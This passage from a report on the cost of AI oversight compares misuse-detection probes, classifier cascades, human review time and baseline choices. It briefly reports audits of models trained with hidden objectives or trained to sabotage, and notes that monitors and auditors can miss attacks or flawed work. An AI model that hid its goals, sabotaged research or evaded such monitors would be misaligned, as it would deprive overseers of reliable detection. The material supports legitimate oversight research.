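Three of these costs are illustrative because the real ones depend on the model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps confidential for commercial reasons. This matters little for the EMA probe, whose assumed 0.1% is probably an overestimate, since reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B adds only about 0.001%. It matters more for the retrained layer, because its roughly sixfold saving over the 25% classifier depends on an assumed cost. The layer would still be cheaper than the classifier unless its real cost were about six times the assumed one.

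In a cascade with the full-sized model as the second stage, the EMA probe and the retrained layer each reduced the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The EMA probe was the better first stage for budgets below 5% of the full model's cost. By the cascade formula, at a 5% budget the retrained layer itself uses 4.25 percentage points, which leaves enough to escalate only 0.75% of prompts, while the probe can escalate 4.9%.

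Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculated these costs from harmless prompts alone, assuming that harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic. Some of these prompts came from a benchmark of requests that only look dangerous, which set off more false alarms than ordinary questions do. The cascade would therefore probably escalate less often, and cost less, on ordinary traffic. None of the attacks in the test set targeted these monitors, so the monitors could miss more attacks from people who know about them.

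### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. It compares probes that read Gemini's activations with Gemini models prompted to judge the same requests.

They report that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language-model monitor. In their cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

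The monitors behind the 10,000-fold figure do not protect equally well. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash. Their weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the average hides a larger gap in missed attacks. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash 21%.

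In the cascade analysis, "cost" means the API expense of running the language model, not the number of operations. The calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out reasoning tokens, which makes Pro look cheaper than it is. A probe makes no API call and has no list price, so any price ratio between the language model and a probe depends on how one prices the probe. The FLOP ratios above, of 12,000 to 760,000, make a price ratio over 10,000 plausible.

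The cascade formula can be used to check the 1/50 figure. If the first stage costs almost nothing, the cascade costs f times as much as running Flash on everything, where f is the share of prompts passed to Flash. A cost of 1/50 therefore implies that 2% of prompts are passed on. Kramár and colleagues give this share as 8% in most places and about 3% in an appendix. If every prompt cost the same, 8% would cut the cost by a factor of about 12, and 3% by a factor of about 33.

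One possible explanation is that the escalated prompts were cheaper than average. The test prompts ranged from fewer than 10,000 tokens to more than 900,000, and the price of a Flash call depends on the number of tokens. When items differ this much in length, f has to be the share of tokens that reach the second stage. An operator whose traffic has a different mix of lengths can't expect the same 1/50.

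The baseline also makes the saving look large. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. A cascade that cuts this 100% overhead by a factor of 50 leaves an overhead of 2%. If the baseline were a smaller classifier that adds 25%, the same cascade would cut the overhead by a factor of about 12.

### Fixed costs

The ratios in both studies leave out the cost of building the monitor. The Gemini probes needed only 3,175 training examples, but cybersecurity experts had to select and label the short attack prompts. The researchers also used about 68,000 prompts, many of them generated automatically, to set thresholds and test the results.

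Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts multiplied the training cost by 22, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory and had to be moved in and out during training. Gemini's dimensions are not public, but for a sense of scale, one layer's activations in Gemma 3 27B would take up about 11 gigabytes for a single prompt of a million tokens, at two bytes per number.

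They avoided most of this expense with probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The best of these had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long prompts. But searching for good designs added to the expense. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. They also trained each probe in their main comparison from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. The choice of design mattered far more than the starting point, so a developer with a small budget could skip most of those repetitions.

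A decision that barely affects the marginal cost can greatly affect the fixed cost. Reading all 62 layers of Gemma instead of one keeps the overhead at about 0.001%, but a developer who stores the training activations needs 62 times as much space. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them, since their probes read a single layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read many layers, recommend recomputing the activations during training, which means running the large model again.

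Some of the fixed cost recurs with every new model. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's activations, and those positions will generally represent something else in the next model. The developer can reuse the labelled examples but has to run them through the new model, retrain the probe, reset its threshold and test it against attacks again. A text classifier can stay in place when the model changes, although it may also need updating if the new model writes differently.

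### The break-even volume

The total cost of a monitor is its fixed cost F plus its marginal cost m times the number of items N. A probe and an alternative cost the same when F_probe + m_probe × N equals F_alternative + m_alternative × N, which gives:

> break-even volume = (F_probe − F_alternative) ÷ (m_alternative − m_probe)

Above this volume the probe is cheaper, provided that it has the higher fixed cost and the lower marginal cost.

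Suppose the hypothetical service could build a probe for $200,000 or set up an existing text classifier for $20,000. The probe's marginal cost is close to zero. If the classifier adds 2% to the cost of a one-cent exchange, or $0.0002, the probe breaks even after $180,000 ÷ $0.0002, or 900 million exchanges. At a million exchanges a day, that takes almost two and a half years. If the classifier adds 25%, the probe breaks even after 72 million exchanges, or 72 days. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would need almost 20 years to recover the probe's extra upfront cost, even against the classifier that adds 25%.

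Retraining lengthens the payback period. If the service changes its model every 180 days and each change costs $30,000 in retraining, the probe saves $36,000 per model against the 2% classifier, which leaves $6,000 after retraining. At that rate, it would take 30 models to pay back the original $180,000. Against the 25% classifier, the probe saves $450,000 per model and pays back the original cost before the first model is replaced.

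These calculations assume that the two monitors raise the same number of flags. Each flag costs the hypothetical service $6 to review. If the probe flagged one more harmless exchange in every 30,000 than the 2% classifier did, the extra review would cost $0.0002 per exchange. That would cancel the whole saving in computation, so the probe would never break even.

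## Human time

The $6 that the hypothetical service pays to review each flag is based on an assumed review time of six minutes. The time a reviewer actually needs is harder to measure than the time a computation takes, because people can finish sooner by checking less.

### What to count

The simplest measure is minutes per judgment, the time one person takes to judge one item. Multiplying it by the number of items and the number of people who judge each item gives total person-hours. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute call handled by an AI voice agent. At that rate, 100 calls a week with three raters per call would require 300 judgments, or about 35 person-hours.

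Expert and lay hours need separate totals because a lawyer or an AI safety researcher costs more than a crowdworker and is harder to replace. Waiting time, such as a night in the hypothetical service's review queue, should be counted separately from working time. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents took three people six calendar days, or 18 person-days of work.

### Time saved and defects missed

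Suppose two analysts use the same AI model to draft a one-page financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saved 28 more minutes, but that brief still has two wrong figures that someone will have to deal with later.

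The example comes from *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher. Lijo proposes reporting two quantities together:

> time saved = 1 − (average time with the tool ÷ average time without it)
>
> excess escaped defects = share of finished work with a defect when people use the tool − the same share when they don't

A defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a failing test. To measure the second quantity, someone has to audit the finished work from both arms of the study (with and without the tool) without knowing which arm each piece came from.

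If the tool is no slower and lets through no more defects, it is better on both counts. If it is faster but lets through more, the choice depends on what a defect costs:

> break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ excess escaped defects per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks breaks even if each extra defect takes 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03). If a defect takes 300 minutes to fix, the extra defects add 9 minutes of work per task and half the saving remains. If it takes 900 minutes, they add 27 minutes, and using the tool takes 9 minutes more per task than working without it.

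Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The break-even point is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, so using the model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

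Oversight usually adds time and removes defects, so it saves time overall only if a defect would take up more time than the review needed to catch it. In the hypothetical service, 3,000 minutes of review a day catch 90 harmful exchanges, or one for about every 33 minutes of review. The review therefore saves time if each of those exchanges would otherwise take up more than about 33 minutes of people's time.

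Estimates of time saved also depend on how researchers average their results. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that developers took 19% longer with AI by the geometric mean, which averages proportional changes, and 24% longer when comparing average hours. Most of the gap arises because times varied more with AI. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and with AI half take 50 minutes and half take 200. The geometric mean shows no change because halving and doubling cancel out, but the average task takes 125 minutes, so an employer who pays by the hour would pay 25% more.

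Both slowdown figures are now out of date. Lijo reports that in METR's follow-up from late 2025, returning developers took 18% or 25% less time with AI, again depending on the summary. Only nine developers returned, and METR warned that selection might have affected the results.

### How much checking is worthwhile

A reviewer who checks everything exhaustively wastes time, and one who checks nothing lets every defect through. To find the best amount in between, Lijo adapts a model from 1940s naval search theory. A draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is one, the checker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

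> chance of finding the defect = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Repairing a defect that the checker finds costs R minutes. A defect that escapes costs c minutes later on, which is more than R.

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It finds a defect with probability (q/κ) × e^(−V/κ), and each find saves c − R minutes. The checker should therefore stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute:

> (q/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

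At that point, the share of drafts that still contain a defect is q × e^(−V/κ). Rearranging the equation shows that this share equals κ ÷ (c − R), which doesn't depend on q. The best checking time follows from it:

> threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)
>
> best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

If the AI's error rate is below the threshold, checking isn't worth the time. If the error rate is above the threshold, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but leaves the same share of defects in the finished product. Making defects easier to find reduces that share because it lowers κ, which lowers the threshold.

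In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped defect costs 600. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Putting some error rates into the formula gives:

| True error rate | Rate the checker believes | Checking time per draft | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
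| 10% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |

The last row shows a checker who over-trusts the AI, believing it is ten times more reliable than it is. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking and 0.8 minutes of repairs per draft, but the additional escaped defects add almost 46 minutes, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes. Timing the checker would show only the saving. A checker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the AI is ten times less reliable than it is, loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

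The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs always work, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the checker decides in advance how long to look and minimises total minutes, including minutes lost to escaped defects. If the exponential search formula is replaced with a different one, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects changes with q. The result about over-trust doesn't depend on that formula. Lijo proves that a checker who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer and never lets fewer defects through than one who estimates it correctly, however the chance of detection grows with time.

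### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine financial figures. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

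When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines, and it switched from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%.

To produce over-trust, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. With the true rate, none did. Under the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. All the missed errors were in lines the reviewer never looked up. Adding a warning to treat the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped, as 17.5% of finished briefs still contained an error.

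This evidence comes from one model following explicit prices, with no human subjects. Nine lookups always exposed the error, so the test couldn't show whether escaped defects stay constant when a search can fail. Lijo planted the errors, and the over-trust comparison used only 40 briefs. The preprint's single author fixed the analysis plan before the main run but did not register it externally.

### Studies that timed people

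In Los Angeles, court staff review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the person sued usually hasn't responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) built an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements and quotes the relevant passages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. The sample size of 204 in the results is the number of paired case reviews, not people.

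Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Worledge and colleagues scored every decision in both arms against the majority view of three trained annotators. But accuracy counts wrongly rejected cases as well as missed defects, and serious defects were rare. Of the 11 reviews in which a defect should have blocked the judgment, students rejected 8 (73%) without the assistant and 9 (82%) with it.

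The assistant saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies about 5.8 minutes per case without it and 4.3 with it. The court's attorneys average about four minutes per case, so adopting the tool might not save the court time, but it might help the court catch more defects. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. The annotators averaged 14.1 minutes per case. The students differed from court staff in ways that could matter. They were new to the task, worked from a checklist, and had up to ten minutes per case, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

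*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving. It presents a system that checks the claims in a scientific paper and writes a report for the human reviewer. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with a report from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and one with a FactReview report.

| Condition | Minutes per paper | Issues found per paper | Minutes per issue |
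|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Yue and colleagues audited quality in all three conditions. Adjudicators matched each reviewer's findings to a reference list without knowing whether the reviewer had had help. However, FactReview's software drafted that list before annotators corrected and extended it, so the list may favour the kinds of issue the system is good at finding.

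Timing started when the student opened the paper, after the reports had been generated. In its main tests, FactReview could take up to 60 minutes per paper. A reviewer who requested a report and waited the full hour for it would finish after about 85 minutes, only 11% sooner than without help. The reviewer could do other work during that hour, so the report would still save labour, but the author would get the review only slightly sooner.

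*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. In the first experiment, 475 people spent about 800 hours rating 1,918 sentences without AI help, at 25.2 ratings per hour, or 2.4 minutes per rating. The majority vote of several people was right for 80.6% of sentences, while an AI fact-checker alone was right for 87.7%. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and using human votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

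The gain of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about 31 more correctly labeled sentences. At that experiment's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, people would need about 61 hours to rate the 280 sentences. At the 14.2 ratings per hour they managed in later experiments on harder sentences, they would need 108 hours. Each additional correct label therefore took roughly two to three and a half hours of human work.

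Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance, scoring all ten groups against the same reference labels. On the 280 sentences, unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Raters shown the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The main results give the raters' pace only as an average across the ten groups, so they don't show which kind of help saved time.

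In a later round, when raters had more experience, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% for individual raters, which Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. But the average pace had also fallen to 13 ratings per hour, about half that of the first experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from slower, more careful checking. That average includes the assisted groups, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the slower pace.

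More time doesn't guarantee better judgments, either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people question an AI model before answering hard questions on law, medicine and an artificial language. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question and were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Anyone who adds a human check should test whether it improves on accepting the AI's answer.

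### The hours in an alignment audit

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* argues for automating audits partly because they take a lot of researchers' time. Testing the auditors takes time too. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models for comparing audit methods. Teams that know the answer can't repeat the exercise, so each test needs new auditors.

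*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which an expert had two hours to tell three models trained to misbehave from two harmless ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and summary reports. The expert, who audits Anthropic's models before release, then classified all five correctly within the time allowed, which works out to 24 minutes per model. The agent's reports and scores alone identified only one of the three bad models, because the evidence against the other two was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts. The bad models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so a harder case could take much longer.

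*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports hours more fully. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of research records, some of which contained deliberate flaws. Each audit allowed up to 90 minutes of active work, for a total of at most 156 person-hours. This total excludes the time auditors spent writing progress reports. Auditors could also pause the timer while an experiment or AI agent was running if they had nothing else to do.

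The auditors did little better than chance at telling flawed records from sound ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 after 90 minutes. It was 0.51 after 30 minutes, but the difference is too uncertain to show that the extra hour helped. Pooling the three to six human audits of each record gave a score of 47% for identifying the flaws, while two audits by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 45.5%. Both figures assume that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from the reports. The human audits took up to 4.5 hours per record for three audits and 9 hours for six. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost up to $450 and $900 respectively, so the two AI audits would be cheaper if they cost less than the human audits of the same record.

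An AI auditor that reads tens of thousands of messages can cost far more than the people who direct it. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the 18 person-days come to 144 hours at eight hours a day. Even at $200 an hour, that is $28,800 of labour, compared with roughly $400,000 of API credits at list price.

### From hours to money

Converting hours to money requires a wage, and the choice of wage can change the cost ratio severalfold. Sayyad and colleagues compare their 35 weekly hours of human rating with a few dollars of API calls and give a difference of about two orders of magnitude, which they call a directional estimate. If the calls cost $5, human rating costs 140 times as much at $20 an hour and 420 times as much at $60.

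They add that the difference remains about this large if people spot-check 10% of the ratings and still score every call on the two of eight quality measures where the AI was unreliable. That can't be right, because the spot-check alone would leave about 3.5 hours of human work, which limits the saving to a factor of ten. If three raters still have to listen to 100 five-minute calls to score the two measures, that takes another 25 hours, and total human time would fall by less than a third.

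Wages are also a poor measure of expert time when experts are in short supply. At four minutes each, 30,000 default judgments take the Los Angeles court 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. At the annotators' pace of 14.1 minutes each, they would take 7,050 hours. If the court can't hire two or three more trained lawyers, its staff would have to drop other work to review at that pace. Alignment audits likewise take auditors' time away from other safety research.

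Because reviewers tire, review times measured in a short study can be too low for a full working day. The law students' session lasted four hours, including 80 minutes of training, while the hypothetical service needs 50 hours of review every day. Sayyad and colleagues argue that an AI judge has the advantage of not tiring, but they base this on how such systems work, not on a measured decline in their human raters. Reviewers of real traffic also see few harmful items, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it. A study in which a third or half of the items are defective could therefore overstate how many defects a reviewer would catch per hour in ordinary use, even without fatigue. Lijo notes that the test on AI reviewers provides no evidence on how rarity affects detection.

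## The alternative a method is compared with

A team's claim that its oversight is cheap depends on the baseline it chooses, even if the team has counted every FLOP and every hour of review. The hypothetical service's monitor costs $3,100 a day, including human review, and catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges. The table compares it with six baselines. In this example, the best rival monitor costs $500 a day to run and raises 450 flags, while a keyword filter costs $1 and raises 600. Both also catch 90 harmful exchanges.

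| Baseline | Question it answers | Daily cost of the baseline | Result for the new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | How much does oversight add to the bill? | $0 | Adds 31% to the cost of the service |
| The operator's previous monitor | What does the upgrade save? | $13,000 | About 4 times cheaper |
| The best existing monitor | Does this improve on what others offer? | $3,200 | 3% cheaper |
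| A simple filter, tuned with equal care | Is the extra complexity worth paying for? | $3,601 | 14% cheaper |
| Random spot checks that catch 90 | Does the monitor pick items better than chance? | $5,400,000 | About 1,700 times cheaper |
| Human review of every exchange | What would it cost people to do the whole job? | $6,000,000 | About 1,900 times cheaper |

The last two baselines make almost any monitor look cheap. Nobody would spend $6 million a day reading the traffic of a service that costs $10,000 to run, so the 1,900-fold saving is hypothetical. Full human review is a sensible baseline where people already do it, as court staff do with default judgments in Los Angeles.

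Random spot checks are a poor way to catch rare harm. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers who read 500 random exchanges a day would find a harmful one about every 20 days. Spot checks are a much stronger baseline for common faults. If 5% of answers contained some error, the same reviewers would find about 25 a day, and the operator might not learn much more about how often errors occur from an elaborate monitor.

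Comparing a system with oversight to the same system without it gives the overhead, which an operator needs for a budget. Computer security researchers also have to measure overhead, since most defences slow down the software they protect. In *SoK*, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues (2019) surveyed 50 papers on such defences and concluded that the proper baseline is usually the original system with its default settings and no defences. A team that first modifies the baseline to suit its defence counts some of the overhead as part of the baseline. The equivalent mistake in AI oversight would be to measure a probe's overhead against a service that already saves its activations for the probe. An earlier version of the survey, *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), found that 12 of the 50 papers lacked a proper baseline and 35 made no comparison with any other system.

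A team can easily compare a new system with its previous one, and the comparison tells existing users what they gain from an upgrade. But a weak old system makes the new one look better. A related trick is to keep using an old baseline after somebody else has beaten it. Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes* gives the example of a paper that improves performance by 20% and a later one that claims a 22% improvement over the same original baseline, though its real advance over the first paper is about 2%.

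Comparing with the best existing method avoids this, but researchers have to run the rival system properly. Heiser suspects that one published paper failed to do so with Heiser's own software, whose default settings at the time included debugging code that made it much slower.

The existing method can also serve as the answer key, in which case a new method gets no credit for finding harm that the existing one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that it has uncovered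 large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### How many cores it takes to beat one

Research on large-scale computing offers a model for testing a method against a simple alternative. In the early 2010s, many groups built systems that spread calculations on large graphs (networks of nodes and links) over many processor cores. They usually reported how much faster their systems ran as they added cores. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, instead asked how many cores each system needed to beat a competent program running on a single core. They called this number the COST, for "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread" (a thread is one sequence of instructions).

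They wrote the single-threaded programs themselves, ran them on a high-end 2014 laptop and compared the times with those other researchers had published for the same data. One task was PageRank, which repeatedly updates a score for each node based on the nodes that link to it. The other was finding which nodes are connected. The Twitter graph has about 1.5 billion links and the graph of UK web pages about 3.7 billion. The times below are in seconds, with the single-threaded programs reading from disk.

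| System | Cores | PageRank, Twitter | PageRank, web | Connectivity, Twitter | Connectivity, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,759 | 1,784 | 8,000 or more |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 1,235 | 200 | 8,000 or more |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 833 | 242 | 714 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 462 | 251 | 800 |
| One thread, simplest program | 1 | 300 | 651 | 153 | 417 |
| One thread, improved program | 1 | 242 | 256 | 15 | 30 |

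Even the simplest program beat most of the large systems. GraphLab was faster on one PageRank task and GraphX on the other, until McSherry and colleagues improved the program. For PageRank, they processed the links in an order that makes better use of the processor's fast memory. For connectivity, they switched to a better algorithm, which made one core 16 times faster than GraphLab's 128 cores on the Twitter graph and 24 times faster on the web graph. The large systems had used a slower algorithm because it is easy to split among machines.

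"Scalability! But at what COST?" defines a system's COST as the hardware configuration it needs to outperform a competent single-threaded program. Using published PageRank results, the paper puts the COST of Naiad at 16 cores and that of GraphLab at 512. GraphX did not outperform the single-threaded program in any configuration its developers had reported, so its COST was unbounded.

A program can scale well because it is inefficient. McSherry and colleagues compared two versions of a Naiad program, one of which stored its data inefficiently. That version sped up more as cores were added, because the extra cores shared the unnecessary work, but it was slower at every number of cores. Its COST was about 100 cores, compared with 10 for the efficient version.

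McSherry and colleagues concede that their comparisons are "neither perfect nor always fair". Putting the Twitter links in the better order takes 179 seconds on one thread. Including that time, their fastest PageRank run, which kept the data in memory, takes 289 seconds, which is again slower than GraphLab's published 249 seconds. GraphLab also rearranges the links among its machines, so a fair comparison has to count both preparations or neither. A system with a high COST may still be worth having if it stays available when a machine fails, or if it solves problems too large for one computer.

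### The same test for an oversight method

An oversight method can be compared with a competent simple monitor, such as one prompted language model that reads each item once, or a linear probe with a well-chosen threshold. The comparison measures how much computation, training data or human time the new method needs before it catches more harm than the simple monitor on the same items, at the same false positive rate.

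Suppose one prompted model catches 80% of harmful items for $100 a day. A new monitor, in which several AI agents debate each item, costs $150 a day per agent. It catches 60% of harmful items with one agent, 70% with two, 78% with four and 84% with eight. The monitor needs eight agents to beat the single model, and eight agents cost $1,200 a day, 12 times as much. A chart of only the monitor's four results would show steady improvement with more agents and leave out this comparison. If the monitor's detection rate had levelled off at 79% instead, it would never beat the single model, and its COST would be unbounded.

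The human check in Recchia and colleagues' experiment failed this kind of test because it was less accurate than simply accepting the model's answer.

The argument for using the strongest simple alternative is that it shows what the new idea contributes. If a keyword filter does nearly as well as a new monitor, most of the monitor's advantage over older systems comes from those systems being bad. Weak baselines can also spread through a field. MIT DSRG's *Scalability! But at what COST?* (2016), a reading group's discussion of the paper, traces the graph systems' problem to a chain of comparisons. Google ran PageRank on many machines because its web graph was enormous. Later researchers compared their systems with Google's approach on much smaller graphs, and then with one another, without checking whether those graphs needed many machines.

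Sometimes there is no simple method to compare with. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and no feasible amount of sampling would detect it. A method that could estimate such a probability would be valuable whatever it cost, so its developers would not need to call it cheap. They should still show that the obvious approaches fail. MIT DSRG proposes that reviewers at least require a paper to argue why a simple, relatively naive implementation isn't good enough.

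Tuning a baseline also takes time that researchers would rather spend on their own method, and MIT DSRG expects many will do it only if reviewers insist. This objection is serious when the baseline is someone else's complicated system, but much weaker when the baseline is simple. The basic PageRank program that McSherry and colleagues print, for example, is under 20 lines long. A team can also report how many hours it spent on the baseline and on its own method, or how many prompts and thresholds it tried for each, so readers can judge whether it tuned both with equal care.

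The strongest objection comes from operators, who already have a system and may want to know only how a new one would change their costs. For the hypothetical service, replacing the old monitor saves $9,900 a day, which would pay back a $365,000 development cost in 37 days. That is a good reason to replace the old monitor, but the keyword filter alone would save $9,399 a day. The new monitor saves only $501 a day more than the filter, so its development cost would take two years to recover. An operator who compares the new monitor only with the current system would miss that the filter is a cheaper way to get 95% of the saving.

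The simple alternative still has to be able to do the job. MIT DSRG notes that a single thread, however efficient, may not respond fast enough for some services, and those services need more cores. Similarly, a check that reads an agent's logs overnight could be as accurate as a live monitor and far cheaper, but it can't stop the agent from deleting a database during the day.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

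Anthropic's weapons classifiers, this report's recurring example of low overhead, are also a good case for comparing baselines because Anthropic has published figures for several generations of the system.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers fine-tuned language models on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the model's answer. On automated tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), the system blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

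"Constitutional Classifiers" compares its fine-tuned classifiers with four baselines: no classifiers, and three versions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is prompted to act as the classifier, without fine-tuning. By the paper's cost formula and Anthropic's list prices, two of the prompted versions would add about 89% to the cost of the service, and the third, which reasons in writing first, would add about 100%. The first two therefore cost about 3.75 times as much as the fine-tuned classifiers. That is exactly the ratio between the prices of Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model on which the fine-tuned classifiers run. A prompted Haiku would cost almost the same as a fine-tuned one, and would be the natural simple baseline for measuring how much protection fine-tuning adds, but all three prompted versions in the main comparison used Sonnet.

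The paper's human testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 23.7% overhead is for a later version that they did not attack.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced the next generation, Constitutional Classifiers++. These figures come from a table in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems. The savings are calculated from the table's computation column.

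| System | Model it guards | Relative computation | Saving with the production system | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 29-fold | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 43-fold | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 8-fold | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | – | 5.1 | 0.050% |

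The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. It uses 50% more compute than the last generation because a larger model now reads the answers. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller classifier in front of it, and the production system replaces that smaller classifier with a probe.

The abstract reports a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. It names that baseline, so the claim is accurate. The relevant figure is 29-fold for a comparison with the last generation, and 8-fold for someone already running the two-stage cascade.

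### Where the savings came from

The 43-fold saving combines several changes. The two-stage cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier alone gave a threefold reduction, which they take as a sign of how much pipeline optimisation matters. The remaining factor is 5.4 ÷ 3, or 1.8. Going from that cascade to the production system saved another factor of 7.9:

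> 3 (updated classifier and pipeline) × 1.8 (rest of the first cascade) × 7.9 (production system) ≈ 43

An operator could have achieved the threefold saving in computation, from 150 to about 50 on the table's scale, by running the updated classifier on all traffic without a cascade. The further 14-fold saving, from about 50 to the production system's 3.5, is the fairest estimate of what the probe and the cascade contribute.

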